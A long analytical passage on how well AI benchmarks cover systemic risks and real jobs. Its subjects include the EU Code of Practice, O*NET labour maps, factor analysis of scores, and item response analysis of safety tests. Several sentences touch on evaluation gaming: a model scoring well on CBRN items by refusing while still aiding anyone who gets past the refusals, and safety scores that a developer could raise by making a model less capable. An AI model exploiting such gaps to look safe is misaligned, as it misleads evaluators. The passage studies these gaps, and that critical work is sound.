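Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model already judged acceptable. The second exemption gives ordinary benchmarks a formal role, because a model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. If those benchmarks left out a dangerous capability, a model could be much better at it than the reference model and still meet this condition. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no other difference that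 would materially raise the risk. Both of these further conditions depend on the developer's judgement, so a coverage map of the benchmarks used for this comparison would be more valuable than one of MMLU.

### A newer index

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the Code with what companies do, but they did not map benchmark questions. The closest successor to *Bench-2-CoP* is *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026), in which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues started from the four systemic risks and looked for benchmarks that bear on them. They linked benchmarks to particular harms and harms to risks, then scored 18 models on 1,188 items from the 19 public benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence.

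This avoids filling cells with exam questions and shows that public tests relevant to loss of control exist. But the result is an index for comparing models, so it is better at showing how a model did on the chosen items than which parts of a risk are untested. Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is uneven across the four risks and that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

The index also differs from the capability cells in *Bench-2-CoP* because its basic score is meant to reflect a model's propensity for harm. Users can combine this score with a capability measure, but that measure is a general intelligence index and does not isolate knowledge of weapons. A model could therefore get a good CBRN score by refusing dangerous requests, even if it would be very helpful to someone who got around the refusals.

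Emmerson and colleagues reworded each item and placed it in a realistic scenario, partly to make memorised answers less useful. This can change what an item tests. A human rater compared 96 of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only eight of the 16 reworded items did, although all eight scenarios did. Seven of the nine companies on the dashboard got their lowest score for manipulation. That result is hard to interpret if many items had changed in meaning.

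Rare categories are also still hard to check. Two language models graded the answers that had no fixed key, and the team compared their grades with those of human raters. This comparison included only five loss-of-control answers. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the humans on all five, but a grader that agreed with people only 55% of the time would do so about once in 20 attempts. On a larger set of 550 loss-of-control answers, the two models' grades had a kappa of 0.78, so at least one of them must sometimes be wrong.

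Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it doesn't represent.

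## Mapping agent benchmarks onto the US labour market

O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, divides the American workforce into roughly 1,000 occupations and describes what people do in each. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting wills and supervising legal assistants. Two teams have matched benchmark items to this database, and their results seem to contradict each other. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, report that 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) reports that benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

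Most of the difference comes from the size of the cells. When both teams' results are expressed in job families, Mercor's coverage is higher.

### From a benchmark task to a job

Wang and colleagues collected benchmarks in which an AI system acts in an environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble work. The collection ranges from SWE-bench to WebShop, a test of online shopping.

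They built two classifications from the database, one for domains and one for skills. The domain classification has 23 job families, divided into occupations and then into tasks. "Prepare adjusting journal entries" is a task for accountants, who belong to the business and finance family. The skill classification has 41 skills that occur in many jobs, such as "Getting Information", arranged in nine groups. GPT-5 read each benchmark task and listed every matching domain and skill. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of the programming exercise "implement bubble sort", which matches the occupational task of writing and maintaining computer programs and the skill of working with computers.

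Wang and colleagues then calculated

coverage = categories with at least one matching benchmark task / all categories

To save money, the study classified only 10,288 of the 72,342 benchmark tasks. It drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, which for most meant 300 tasks. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing a category that makes up one in 1,000 of a benchmark's tasks, so the true coverage may be slightly higher than reported.

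The sampling also changed how much each benchmark counts. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop make up 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample. This is sensible, since the 12,251 shopping requests are much alike, but it means the results describe a collection in which most large benchmarks have roughly equal weight. Classifying every task could have produced a quite different mix of domains.

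Two people reviewed 90 tasks to check GPT-5's labels, and Wang and colleagues report agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The paper's appendix describes a different check, with three reviewers, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. The labels look accurate overall in both checks, but, as with the rare risks in the map of the EU's Code, neither check is good evidence of accuracy in categories with few tasks. A random sample of 90 tasks, for example, would probably include no legal work.

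Some of the disagreements had no right answer. A request to build a music recommendation system could belong to media, because of its subject, or to computing, because it requires programming. Software is useful in every industry, so the rule for classifying such requests affects how dominant computing appears.

### What 56.5% is a percentage of

The paper defines coverage over complete paths through the classification, from a job family down to a single task. The bottom level has 5,806 computer-based tasks, so the DeepLearning.AI article describes the 56.5% as a share of "work activities", which would be about 3,280 tasks.

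Domain coverage in the paper's main results must be the share of the 23 job families with at least one matching benchmark task, so a single bookkeeping exercise is enough to cover all of business and finance. Every domain figure in those results is a multiple of 1/23. The total of 56.5% is 13 out of 23, and the 21.7% for the Remote Labor Index is 5 out of 23. These figures can't be shares of the 5,806 tasks, because the version of the Remote Labor Index in the sample has only nine freelance projects, and they would have to cover 1,260 tasks, or 140 each, to reach 21.7%.

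The skill figures work the same way, and the total of 85.4% is 35 out of 41 skills. The exceptions are three benchmarks whose percentages are ninths, apparently because the team counted the nine skill groups instead of the 41 skills. This makes their coverage look broader than it is. TravelPlanner's skill coverage is given as 44.4%, or four groups out of nine, well above the 26.8% for GAIA, a set of varied research questions. If TravelPlanner's tasks use only one skill from each group, its coverage on the scale used for GAIA is 4 out of 41, or 9.8%.

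The team doesn't say in the appendix which level it counted. The appendix's coverage figures also use a different denominator from the main results. The team estimated how many categories a benchmark would reach with unlimited tasks of the same kind, then reported the share already found. WebShop's domain coverage is 8.7% in the main results and 89.5% in the appendix.

The appendix's sampling results suggest that the rule for when to stop drawing tasks used narrower categories than the main results. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, has 175 tasks, or 35 batches of five. In the main results, these tasks cover seven job families and 23 skills, so at most 30 batches can add anything new. Yet when the team put the tasks in 500 random orders, the rule never ended sampling before the last task. Either the rule counted occupations or tasks instead of job families and skills, or it allowed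 several batches in a row to add nothing.

Mercor's data give the clearest picture of what cell size does, because the benchmarks, the labels and the threshold stay the same throughout.

| Size of cell | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Job family | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Occupation | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Task | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |

A large cell counts as covered if anything inside it is covered. Splitting a covered cell usually leaves some of its parts empty, while splitting an empty cell produces only empty parts. If the parts divide the original cell's weight among them, splitting can therefore lower coverage but not raise it.

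In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe an OpenAI benchmark built around 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The 220 GDPval tasks in Wang and colleagues' sample cover 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%), more than almost any other benchmark. If each task counted only for the occupation it was written for, GDPval would cover 44 of the 1,016 occupations that Wang and colleagues list (4.3%).

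Which of these percentages to use depends on the question. Job families are enough to check whether tests exist in any part of the legal profession, but an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a court clerk's work needs much smaller cells.

### Five prompts or one

Both teams' figures fit a single formula. If cell k has weight wₖ and nₖ matching benchmark items, and a cell needs at least t items to count, then

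coverage = Σ wₖ × [nₖ ≥ t]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues give each job family a weight of 1/23 and set t at 1. Mercor sets t at 5 for each O\*NET task, and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks passes.

The threshold for counting a task as covered matters most when benchmark items are thinly spread. Suppose items fall on occupational tasks at random, and the expected number for a particular task is two. That task has an 86% chance of getting at least one item but only a 5% chance of getting at least five. If the expected number were ten, it would almost certainly meet either threshold.

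GDPval averages five tasks per occupation. If an occupation's five tasks each covered a different part of the job, no part would reach Mercor's threshold without tasks from other benchmarks, and the occupation could remain uncovered.

A higher threshold protects against labelling errors. Mercor, following Wang and colleagues, had a language model tag each prompt with every occupational task it seemed to match. If the model wrongly matched a particular task to one prompt in 10,000, then across 10,000 prompts a task that no benchmark tests would have a 63% chance of at least one false match, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands one kind of prompt will probably do so repeatedly. Mercor compared the tags with experts' judgements only for its own benchmarks.

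Five items is still very few for measuring a model's performance. A model that passes all five could have a true success rate of 60%. An occupation can also count as covered when most of its tasks are not. The 208 covered occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, while the average occupation in the database has about 20 tasks.

### Which benchmarks count

Mercor used 29 benchmarks. It looked for public benchmarks that test agents on realistic, valuable work and on which leading models don't yet get near-perfect scores. It limited the number for each job family so that programming would not dominate. It also included its own APEX benchmarks, some of whose prompts are private.

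Mercor covers 73% of job families and Wang and colleagues only 57%, even though Mercor used a stricter threshold and fewer benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks helps explain the difference. Mercor looked for variety, while Wang and colleagues included many tests of programming and web browsing, which fall in the same few families.

The choice of benchmarks may also explain why the two teams disagree about what drives benchmark builders. Wang and colleagues think that builders mostly follow convenience, choosing work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check, and give little weight to employment or economic value. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill, and concluded that the AI community is focusing on the largest labour markets first. But Mercor had favoured economically valuable tasks and limited the number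 of programming tests when choosing its list, so the link it found between wage bill and coverage is weak evidence about builders in general.

Mercor leaves out benchmarks that models have nearly solved, so a task can count as "uncovered" even though evaluators know that models can do it. This would happen if a new model scored 98% on the only test of some clerical task and Mercor then dropped the test. Mercor acknowledges that this exclusion may understate coverage of easier tasks. It also warns that any incomplete list of benchmarks biases the coverage estimate downwards by an amount that is difficult to bound. The 90% is therefore a provisional upper estimate of the gap, and a poor basis for concluding that nobody knows how well AI does most American work.

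The uncovered 90% of working hours includes work that no software agent could do. Of the 208 covered occupations, 193 are in 12 mostly professional, office and sales families. The other ten families contain 382 occupations, largely manual, care and service jobs, and only 15 of these are covered. If half of all working hours were physical and all the covered hours were digital, the covered 10% would make up 20% of digital hours.

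Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps on the map, since it sells data and evaluations to AI developers and other businesses and says openly that it hopes to help fill them. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. This doesn't make the map wrong, and Mercor lists the map's limitations more candidly than many academic papers do. But several of its choices, including the five-prompt threshold and the removal of nearly solved tests, make the gap look bigger. Readers can switch the map to a one-prompt threshold to see how much changes.

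### Three answers to what is missing

Which gaps look urgent depends on the weights in the formula. Wang and colleagues compared the mix of benchmark tasks with employment, total pay and the share of each job family's tasks that are digital. The next table uses the DeepLearning.AI article's counts for three job families. The percentages are shares of the three families' combined total, and pay is the number of jobs times the median wage.

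| Job family | Benchmark matches | Jobs | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 (69%) | 5.2 million (15%) | $564 billion (20%) |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 (26%) | 18.2 million (53%) | $870 billion (32%) |
| Management | 676 (5%) | 11.0 million (32%) | $1,326 billion (48%) |

Computing has too many tests whether fields are weighted by headcount or by pay. By headcount, office work and management each have a share of tests about 27 points below their share of jobs. By pay, the gap is only 6 points for office work but 43 for management. A developer who could fund only one new benchmark would therefore have a clear reason to choose management when weighting by pay, but no clear choice between the two when weighting by headcount. The choice of weights would also change agents' overall scores, as in the example of a hospital's mix of diagnosis and treatment.

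Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6% of employment and, on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, put the other 92.4% elsewhere. But if computing's 5.2 million jobs were 7.6% of the total, the US would have only 68 million jobs, less than half the real number. The team may have counted only digital work. Computing would be nearer 3% of all jobs, which makes the concentration of benchmarks there more extreme. The figures for management are also inconsistent. The paper gives it 1.4% of 19,179 matches, or about 270, while the article gives 676, though management is badly underrepresented on either count.

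Weighting by digital work is meant to find gaps that agents could soon fill. Management is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and law 70%, yet they receive 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.3% of the matches. Wang and colleagues see these as missed opportunities. Their digital shares come from a language model that had to label every occupational task as either digital or physical, and plenty of work is neither. Persuading two quarrelling employees to cooperate, for example, isn't physical labour, but an agent with a web browser can't do it. The 88% therefore probably overstates how much of management an agent could take on.

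A small share of the matches also doesn't necessarily mean too few items. For law, 0.3% is about 58 matches. If those were 58 comparable tasks, they would measure a model's success rate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to tell a good legal agent from a very poor one. Mercor's map shows five of the seven legal occupations as covered. The problem is that coverage within law is uneven. Mercor found that the tests cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI.

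A skill's share of employment depends partly on how many skills are on the list. Wang and colleagues criticise benchmarks for concentrating on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which they say together account for less than 5% of employment, although their separate figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%. More importantly, they divided each worker among 41 skills according to how important each skill is in the job, so the average skill gets 2.4%. Getting information is above average, and almost everyone does it at work. Its share is small only because there are 40 other skills on the list. The comparison supports the more modest criticism that benchmarks put far more weight on these two skills than jobs do, and very little on dealing with other people.

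Mercor's estimate for working hours uses another set of weights, based on a language model's estimates of how long tasks take. The covered tasks are 5% of all tasks but take up about 10% of working time, so they take more time than average. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* are an alternative source. They rate how often tasks occur and give the number of responses and a standard error for each rating. Frequency isn't the same as time, since a lawyer may answer emails every hour and spend three weeks of the year in a single trial. But the standard errors would let Mercor put an interval around its estimate that 90% of working time isn't covered, at least for the part of the uncertainty that comes from the survey.

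### Who defines the work

Stanford researchers checked O\*NET's task lists by interviewing 132 workers in six occupations for a project called TaskNet. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that the interviews produced 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database, or about 13 per occupation. If every occupation were missing that many tasks and benchmarks tested none of them, Mercor's coverage of tasks would fall from 4.9% to about 3%.

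Interviews also miss tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), TaskNet matched only 75% of the tasks that the database lists for the six occupations. With about 22 people interviewed per occupation, some rare duties will not come up. Whether a task counts as missing also depends partly on wording, since one person may describe as a single task what another splits into three. Still, a benchmark builder who works only from the official list can't notice its gaps, however carefully they choose the weights.

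Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, raise a more political objection. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary institutions can oppress people without anyone intending it. In their view, whoever defines an influential benchmark decides which purposes other researchers' labour will serve and what will count as progress. These decisions look technical, and most of the people affected by them can't realistically challenge them. Branford and Kraft argue that including neglected groups is not enough if the same institutions still decide what a good result is.

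The database used for labour-market maps describes paid American jobs, so it leaves out the work of a parent who looks after a child at home. Weighting by pay makes the average manager count for about two and a half times as much as the average office worker, and puts personal care near the bottom of the list because it is badly paid. This weighting is hard to defend as a measure of what people need, though an economist might defend it as a measure of what employers value.

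The natural reply is that readers can contest explicit weights. Every benchmark has weights, usually hidden in the number of items of each kind. Once a team publishes its cells and counts, anyone who objects to weighting by pay can switch to headcount and see what changes, as in the table above. *JobBench* departs further from weighting by pay. It argues that economic value alone is not enough, criticises GDPval for relying on it, and asks instead which work people in a profession want to hand over.

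Branford and Kraft anticipate something like this reply. They accept that benchmarks are open in principle, but point out that well-funded companies have most of the capacity to turn results into products and influence. A court clerk can recalculate Mercor's map without affecting what any laboratory trains its models to do. Foody writes that laboratories want models that do economically valuable work, which suggests whose weights they will adopt. Publishing weights does make disagreement possible, which is a real advantage over a bare leaderboard. But that doesn't mean the people who disagree will have any influence, and outsiders still can't inspect Mercor's private prompts.

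### Related to work, but not much like it

A benchmark task can belong in a cell without closely resembling the job. Wang and colleagues call a task relevant if it concerns some kind of work, and representative if it has the scope, context and complexity of that work in practice. Adding up a column of expenses is relevant to accountancy but not representative of it, because an accountant would also have to find missing receipts and ask a colleague why two receipts have the same number.

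As a rough indicator of realism, Wang and colleagues counted the skills and domains GPT-5 had assigned to each benchmark task. Of the tasks, 27.0% needed only one skill, about 40% needed two or three, and 32.6% needed four or more. Most tasks (77.1%) involved more than one domain, but only 8.5% involved more than three.

A benchmark made up of simple tasks can still have high coverage, because coverage is measured across all its tasks together. ColBench, whose tasks were generated automatically, covers 10 of the 23 job families and 20 of the 41 skills, nearly as many as GDPval. Yet Wang and colleagues single it out for tasks that capture only simplified fragments of work. A set of one-skill exercises could cover every skill without ever requiring an agent to combine two. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of four skills, and the failures are independent, it will complete a job that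 needs all four only 66% of the time.

The number of skills is an imperfect measure of realism. Some real work, such as transcribing a recording, needs few skills, and a puzzle can need many without resembling anybody's job. Wang and colleagues also didn't apply the same count to a sample of real assignments, so there is no baseline for judging whether 27.0% is too high.

They also broke down records of agents at work into small meaningful steps and used the number of steps to measure each task's complexity. Finding an option in Google Travel's menus is at level 2, for example, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is at level 14. When a language model compared tasks from neighbouring levels, its ranking matched theirs 82.6% of the time. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks were at level 6 or below. Even in software engineering, where agents have had the most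 practice, success fell sharply as tasks became longer. A job family may therefore count as covered even if benchmarks include only its short tasks, which leaves evaluators with almost no evidence about the longer tasks, where agents are most likely to fail.

Better benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness, because the tasks come from a wide range of digital work. But they don't think even very high scores would show that an agent could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the instructions, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

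## Whether correlated scores make coverage unnecessary

An empty cell in a coverage map matters less if evaluators can predict how a model would do there. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others, so scores on a few tests may be enough to estimate the rest. If so, writing items for the empty cells would mostly confirm those estimates.

The strongest current evidence for this view comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible combinations. They hid some of these scores and predicted them from the others. The predictions were best when they summarised each model in two numbers. Scores on five benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. To test the method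 on new releases, they predicted the scores of 27 models using five of each model's own scores and otherwise only data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points.

The predictions also preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings on each benchmark, with a tolerance of five points. That tolerance makes the result less impressive, because leading models often differ by less than five points. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one could safely skip most of the tests, but would have little need for all 133 benchmarks even without the predictions.

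Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't claim that the other benchmarks are unnecessary. They point out that running a test can also show where a model fails or whether it may have seen the questions before. The bigger limitation for coverage maps is that their data include a benchmark only if at least eight models have scores on it. A developer can use the method to avoid running a new model on an existing test, but not to predict scores on a test that nobody has written.

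### Hardt on rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt believes AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), is about why benchmarks have nevertheless worked. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms but argues that rankings have held up surprisingly well.

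Researchers tested whether model rankings carry over to a different dataset using ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Koyejo describes a similar result from 2019 in *Compass and certificate*. On newly collected ImageNet test images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

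Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, which limits any support it gives to running only a few tests. One reason is how these benchmarks add up results. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and ranks higher. The benchmark's makers then add two weak models, which lose to both A and B on those two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. If models are ranked by the number of comparisons they win, B now leads A by seven wins to six, although neither model has changed.

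The other reason is unequal preparation. Some developers train their models on material much like the test, and Hardt compares such models to students who crammed for an exam. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same extra training on each benchmark's task before testing it. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders. For 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang (2026) gives an average of 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks ordered roughly 24% of pairs differently. After the extra training, the average was 0.76, according to PaperNotes' summary of *Train-before-Test*, so they ordered about 12% of pairs differently. A single dimension described the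 scores after this training almost completely.

This is good evidence that models differ mainly in one underlying potential, but it is less relevant to people who use models as released. If one model has had more training in bookkeeping than another, it will be better at bookkeeping today, regardless of what the other could have learned. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging performance in deployment. The lower figure of 0.52 is more relevant to a user who wants to know whether an untested cell matters.

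### Factor analysis from a small table

Researchers use factor analysis to find a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores correlate. Here are invented correlations between four benchmarks across a large group of models.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Geometry | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
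| Translation | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Summaries | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, which suggests a general factor that affects every test. A test's correlation with this factor is its loading. If the tests shared only the general factor, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for the two mathematics tests and 0.6 for the two language tests give 0.48 for each pair of one mathematics test and one language test, as in the table. But they give 0.64 for algebra with geometry and 0.36 for translation with summaries, both 0.16 too low. Adding a mathematics factor and a language factor, each with loadings of 0.4, raises both correlations by the missing 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4).

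The square of a test's loading on a factor is the share of the test's variation that the factor explains. The general factor explains 64% of the variation in the mathematics tests and 36% in the language tests, or 50% on average. The two narrower factors explain another 16%, and the remaining 34% is noise or specific to individual tests. The general factor therefore explains 76% (50 out of 66) of the variation that the tests share (the common variance).

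Two separate abilities, mathematics and language, would produce exactly the same correlations in the table without a general factor if they correlated 0.74 with each other. A strong general factor is a compact description of the scores, but showing that models have a single general ability requires other evidence.

### Does the general factor just measure size?

Several teams have found a strong general factor in real scores. Ilić and Gignac, who studied 591 open models in 2024, called theirs "Artificial General Ability". Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that this factor explained 85% of the variation, while Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives 65.6%. The lower figure matches the factor's average loading of 0.81, since 0.81² is about 0.656. Kearns suspected that such factors are largely proxies for model size.

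Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve recalling the properties of listed objects, and the lowest, 0.11, was between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

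Kearns compared three ways of explaining these scores. In the equations, b is the list of one model's 19 scores.

- *Latent factor model:* b = Lf + e. The list f contains the model's levels of five capabilities, L contains the loadings, and e contains errors specific to each task. Size plays no part.
- *Observational scaling law:* b ≈ Wt. Here t contains five principal components, chosen to reproduce as much of the variation in scores as possible, and W contains their weights. There is no error term, so a quirk in one task's format can distort the estimated capabilities.
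- *Structured capabilities model:* b′ = Lf + e, where f = w log n + u. The number of parameters is n, w is how much each capability grows with size, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain.

The third model uses transformed scores because performance usually rises slowly with size, then quickly, and then levels off:

b′ = β + (1/α) log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

Here c is the score from guessing, and α and β depend on how sharply a task separates models and how hard it is. On a task with two options, for example, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the logarithm is zero.

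In the latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the communal variance. Of the 19 tasks, 15 loaded most heavily on this factor, and model size explained 47.4% of the differences between models on it. In the structured model, no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by leaving out model size.

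The results don't quite support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So transforming the scores had already removed the dominant factor before size entered the model. A relationship with size also wouldn't make the factor an illusion, just as a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary even though children's vocabulary grows with age. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks only fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect the amount and quality of training, which the number of parameters doesn't capture, and some may come from the shared multiple-choice format, much as a shared format can raise correlations between questionnaires.

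The fit statistics are mixed too. By RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, the latent factor model fitted best with transformed scores and without size, at 0.062, compared with 0.068 when size was included and 0.088 with raw scores. But the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, was lower, and therefore better, with size (218,743) than without it (222,038). Size evidently helps to predict scores, though the assumption that it acts only through five capabilities isn't perfect.

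Kearns's prediction test is the part of the study most relevant to coverage, because it simulates an empty cell. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weaker 80% of models to estimate how scores on the missing task depend on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from that relationship. The figures below are average squared errors on the transformed scale.

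| Method | All 19 tasks | Penguins in a table | Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.082 | 5.879 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 | 0.094 | 10.087 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 1.112 | 25.289 |

The difference between the top two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from the task on temporal sequences. But both methods did much better than size alone, so scores on other tasks contain useful information about a missing score.

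Prediction is more useful for some missing tasks than for others. The structured model's error was about 70 times larger for temporal sequences than for the penguin task, which closely resembles one of the other 18 tasks. If nobody had written the temporal sequences task, an evaluator could not have known that it was one of the tasks that are hard to predict. Kearns also had scores on the missing task from thousands of weaker models, but an evaluator would have no such scores for a part of the domain that no task covers.

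The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Its creators said it had become obsolete because its benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. Many of its entries were also closely related models. Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 4,395. The study shows that size was an important reason why older open models' scores were correlated, but outsiders can't repeat it on the leading closed models whose developers keep parameter counts secret. Judging by Zeng and Papailiopoulos's two numbers, current scores also seem to have a simple structure, but it could come from size, better training data or general progress over time.

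### Safety tests that also measure reasoning

Benchmark scores are averages, and an average can hide questions that measure different things. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 released a method for examining individual questions, described in Ai2's *BenchMIRT*. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's abilities and the properties of test questions at the same time. The multidimensional version allows for more than one ability. With two, its usual form is

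log-odds of a correct answer = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the question depends on each, and d is its difficulty. If a₂ is zero, the second ability makes no difference to the model's chances on that question.

Ai2 fitted such a model to results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten came from Ai2's safety suite. Without using those labels, the analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Both appeared again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

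Most benchmarks measured roughly what their makers intended, with some exceptions. BBQ, which supplied nearly all the questions on discriminatory bias in the map of the EU's Code, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful requests were more closely related to safety, while scores on the harmless ones, which test whether a model refuses too often, were more closely related to reasoning.

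WMDP tests dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. Ai2 counts refusals and wrong answers as successes, so models with better reasoning got lower scores. A developer could raise a model's score by making it less capable.

Researchers had already suspected that safety tests partly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, and warned that developers could present gains in general capability as progress on safety. Ai2's method adds detail about which questions account for this correlation.

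BBQ may still test bias, because item response models can only detect abilities on which the sampled models differ. If all 100 models relied on stereotypes to about the same extent, the differences in their BBQ scores would come from reasoning, even if every question was an excellent test of bias. A new model that relied on stereotypes much more would then do badly on BBQ, and an evaluator who had dropped the benchmark as redundant would miss the bias.

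The number of dimensions also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 found dimensions for reasoning and safety after choosing tests of both, and adding tests of translation or image recognition might have produced more. Safety may itself have several dimensions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats safety benchmarks as tests of varied harms with no unified ability behind them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports an audit of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that rejected a single factor even within that one benchmark. However, the paper says that the analysis can't identify what the additional dimensions represent.

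### Searching for the items a user needs

People usually choose a model for a particular use, and a general factor doesn't show whether anybody has tested models on that use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking this. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool searches for relevant items among 70,000 drawn from more than 20 benchmark collections.

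The search starts with a language model turning the request into better search terms, because a phrase like "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia" doesn't look much like a test question. It worked best when the model wrote three example questions in different formats. The tool then finds the benchmark items closest in meaning to those examples. Finally, another language model removes items that are clearly off topic, based on the subject, the skills required, and whether success would be evidence of competence at the user's task.

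Ten specialists in language processing checked the results, making three judgements on each of the top 20 items in 71 searches, or 4,260 in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the items' relevance 0.70 on average for a set of new requests, close to the automated judge's 0.67. For requests that already had a dedicated benchmark, they gave only 0.58, while the judge gave 0.88. The specialists' rankings of items by relevance correlated weakly to moderately with the judge's (0.15 to 0.50), and the specialists didn't agree much with one another. For three of the five types of request, Diddee and colleagues checked only the ten searches that the judge had rated highest. The tool is good enough for finding items to read, but its percentages are rough estimates.

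Those percentages vary widely between programming languages. When the request was to write a function in a particular language, the judge rated these shares of the retrieved items as relevant:

| Language | Relevant items |
|---|---|
| Python | 87% |
| C++ | 74% |
| Rust | 48% |
| JavaScript | 35% |
| Java | 29% |
| Go | 10% |

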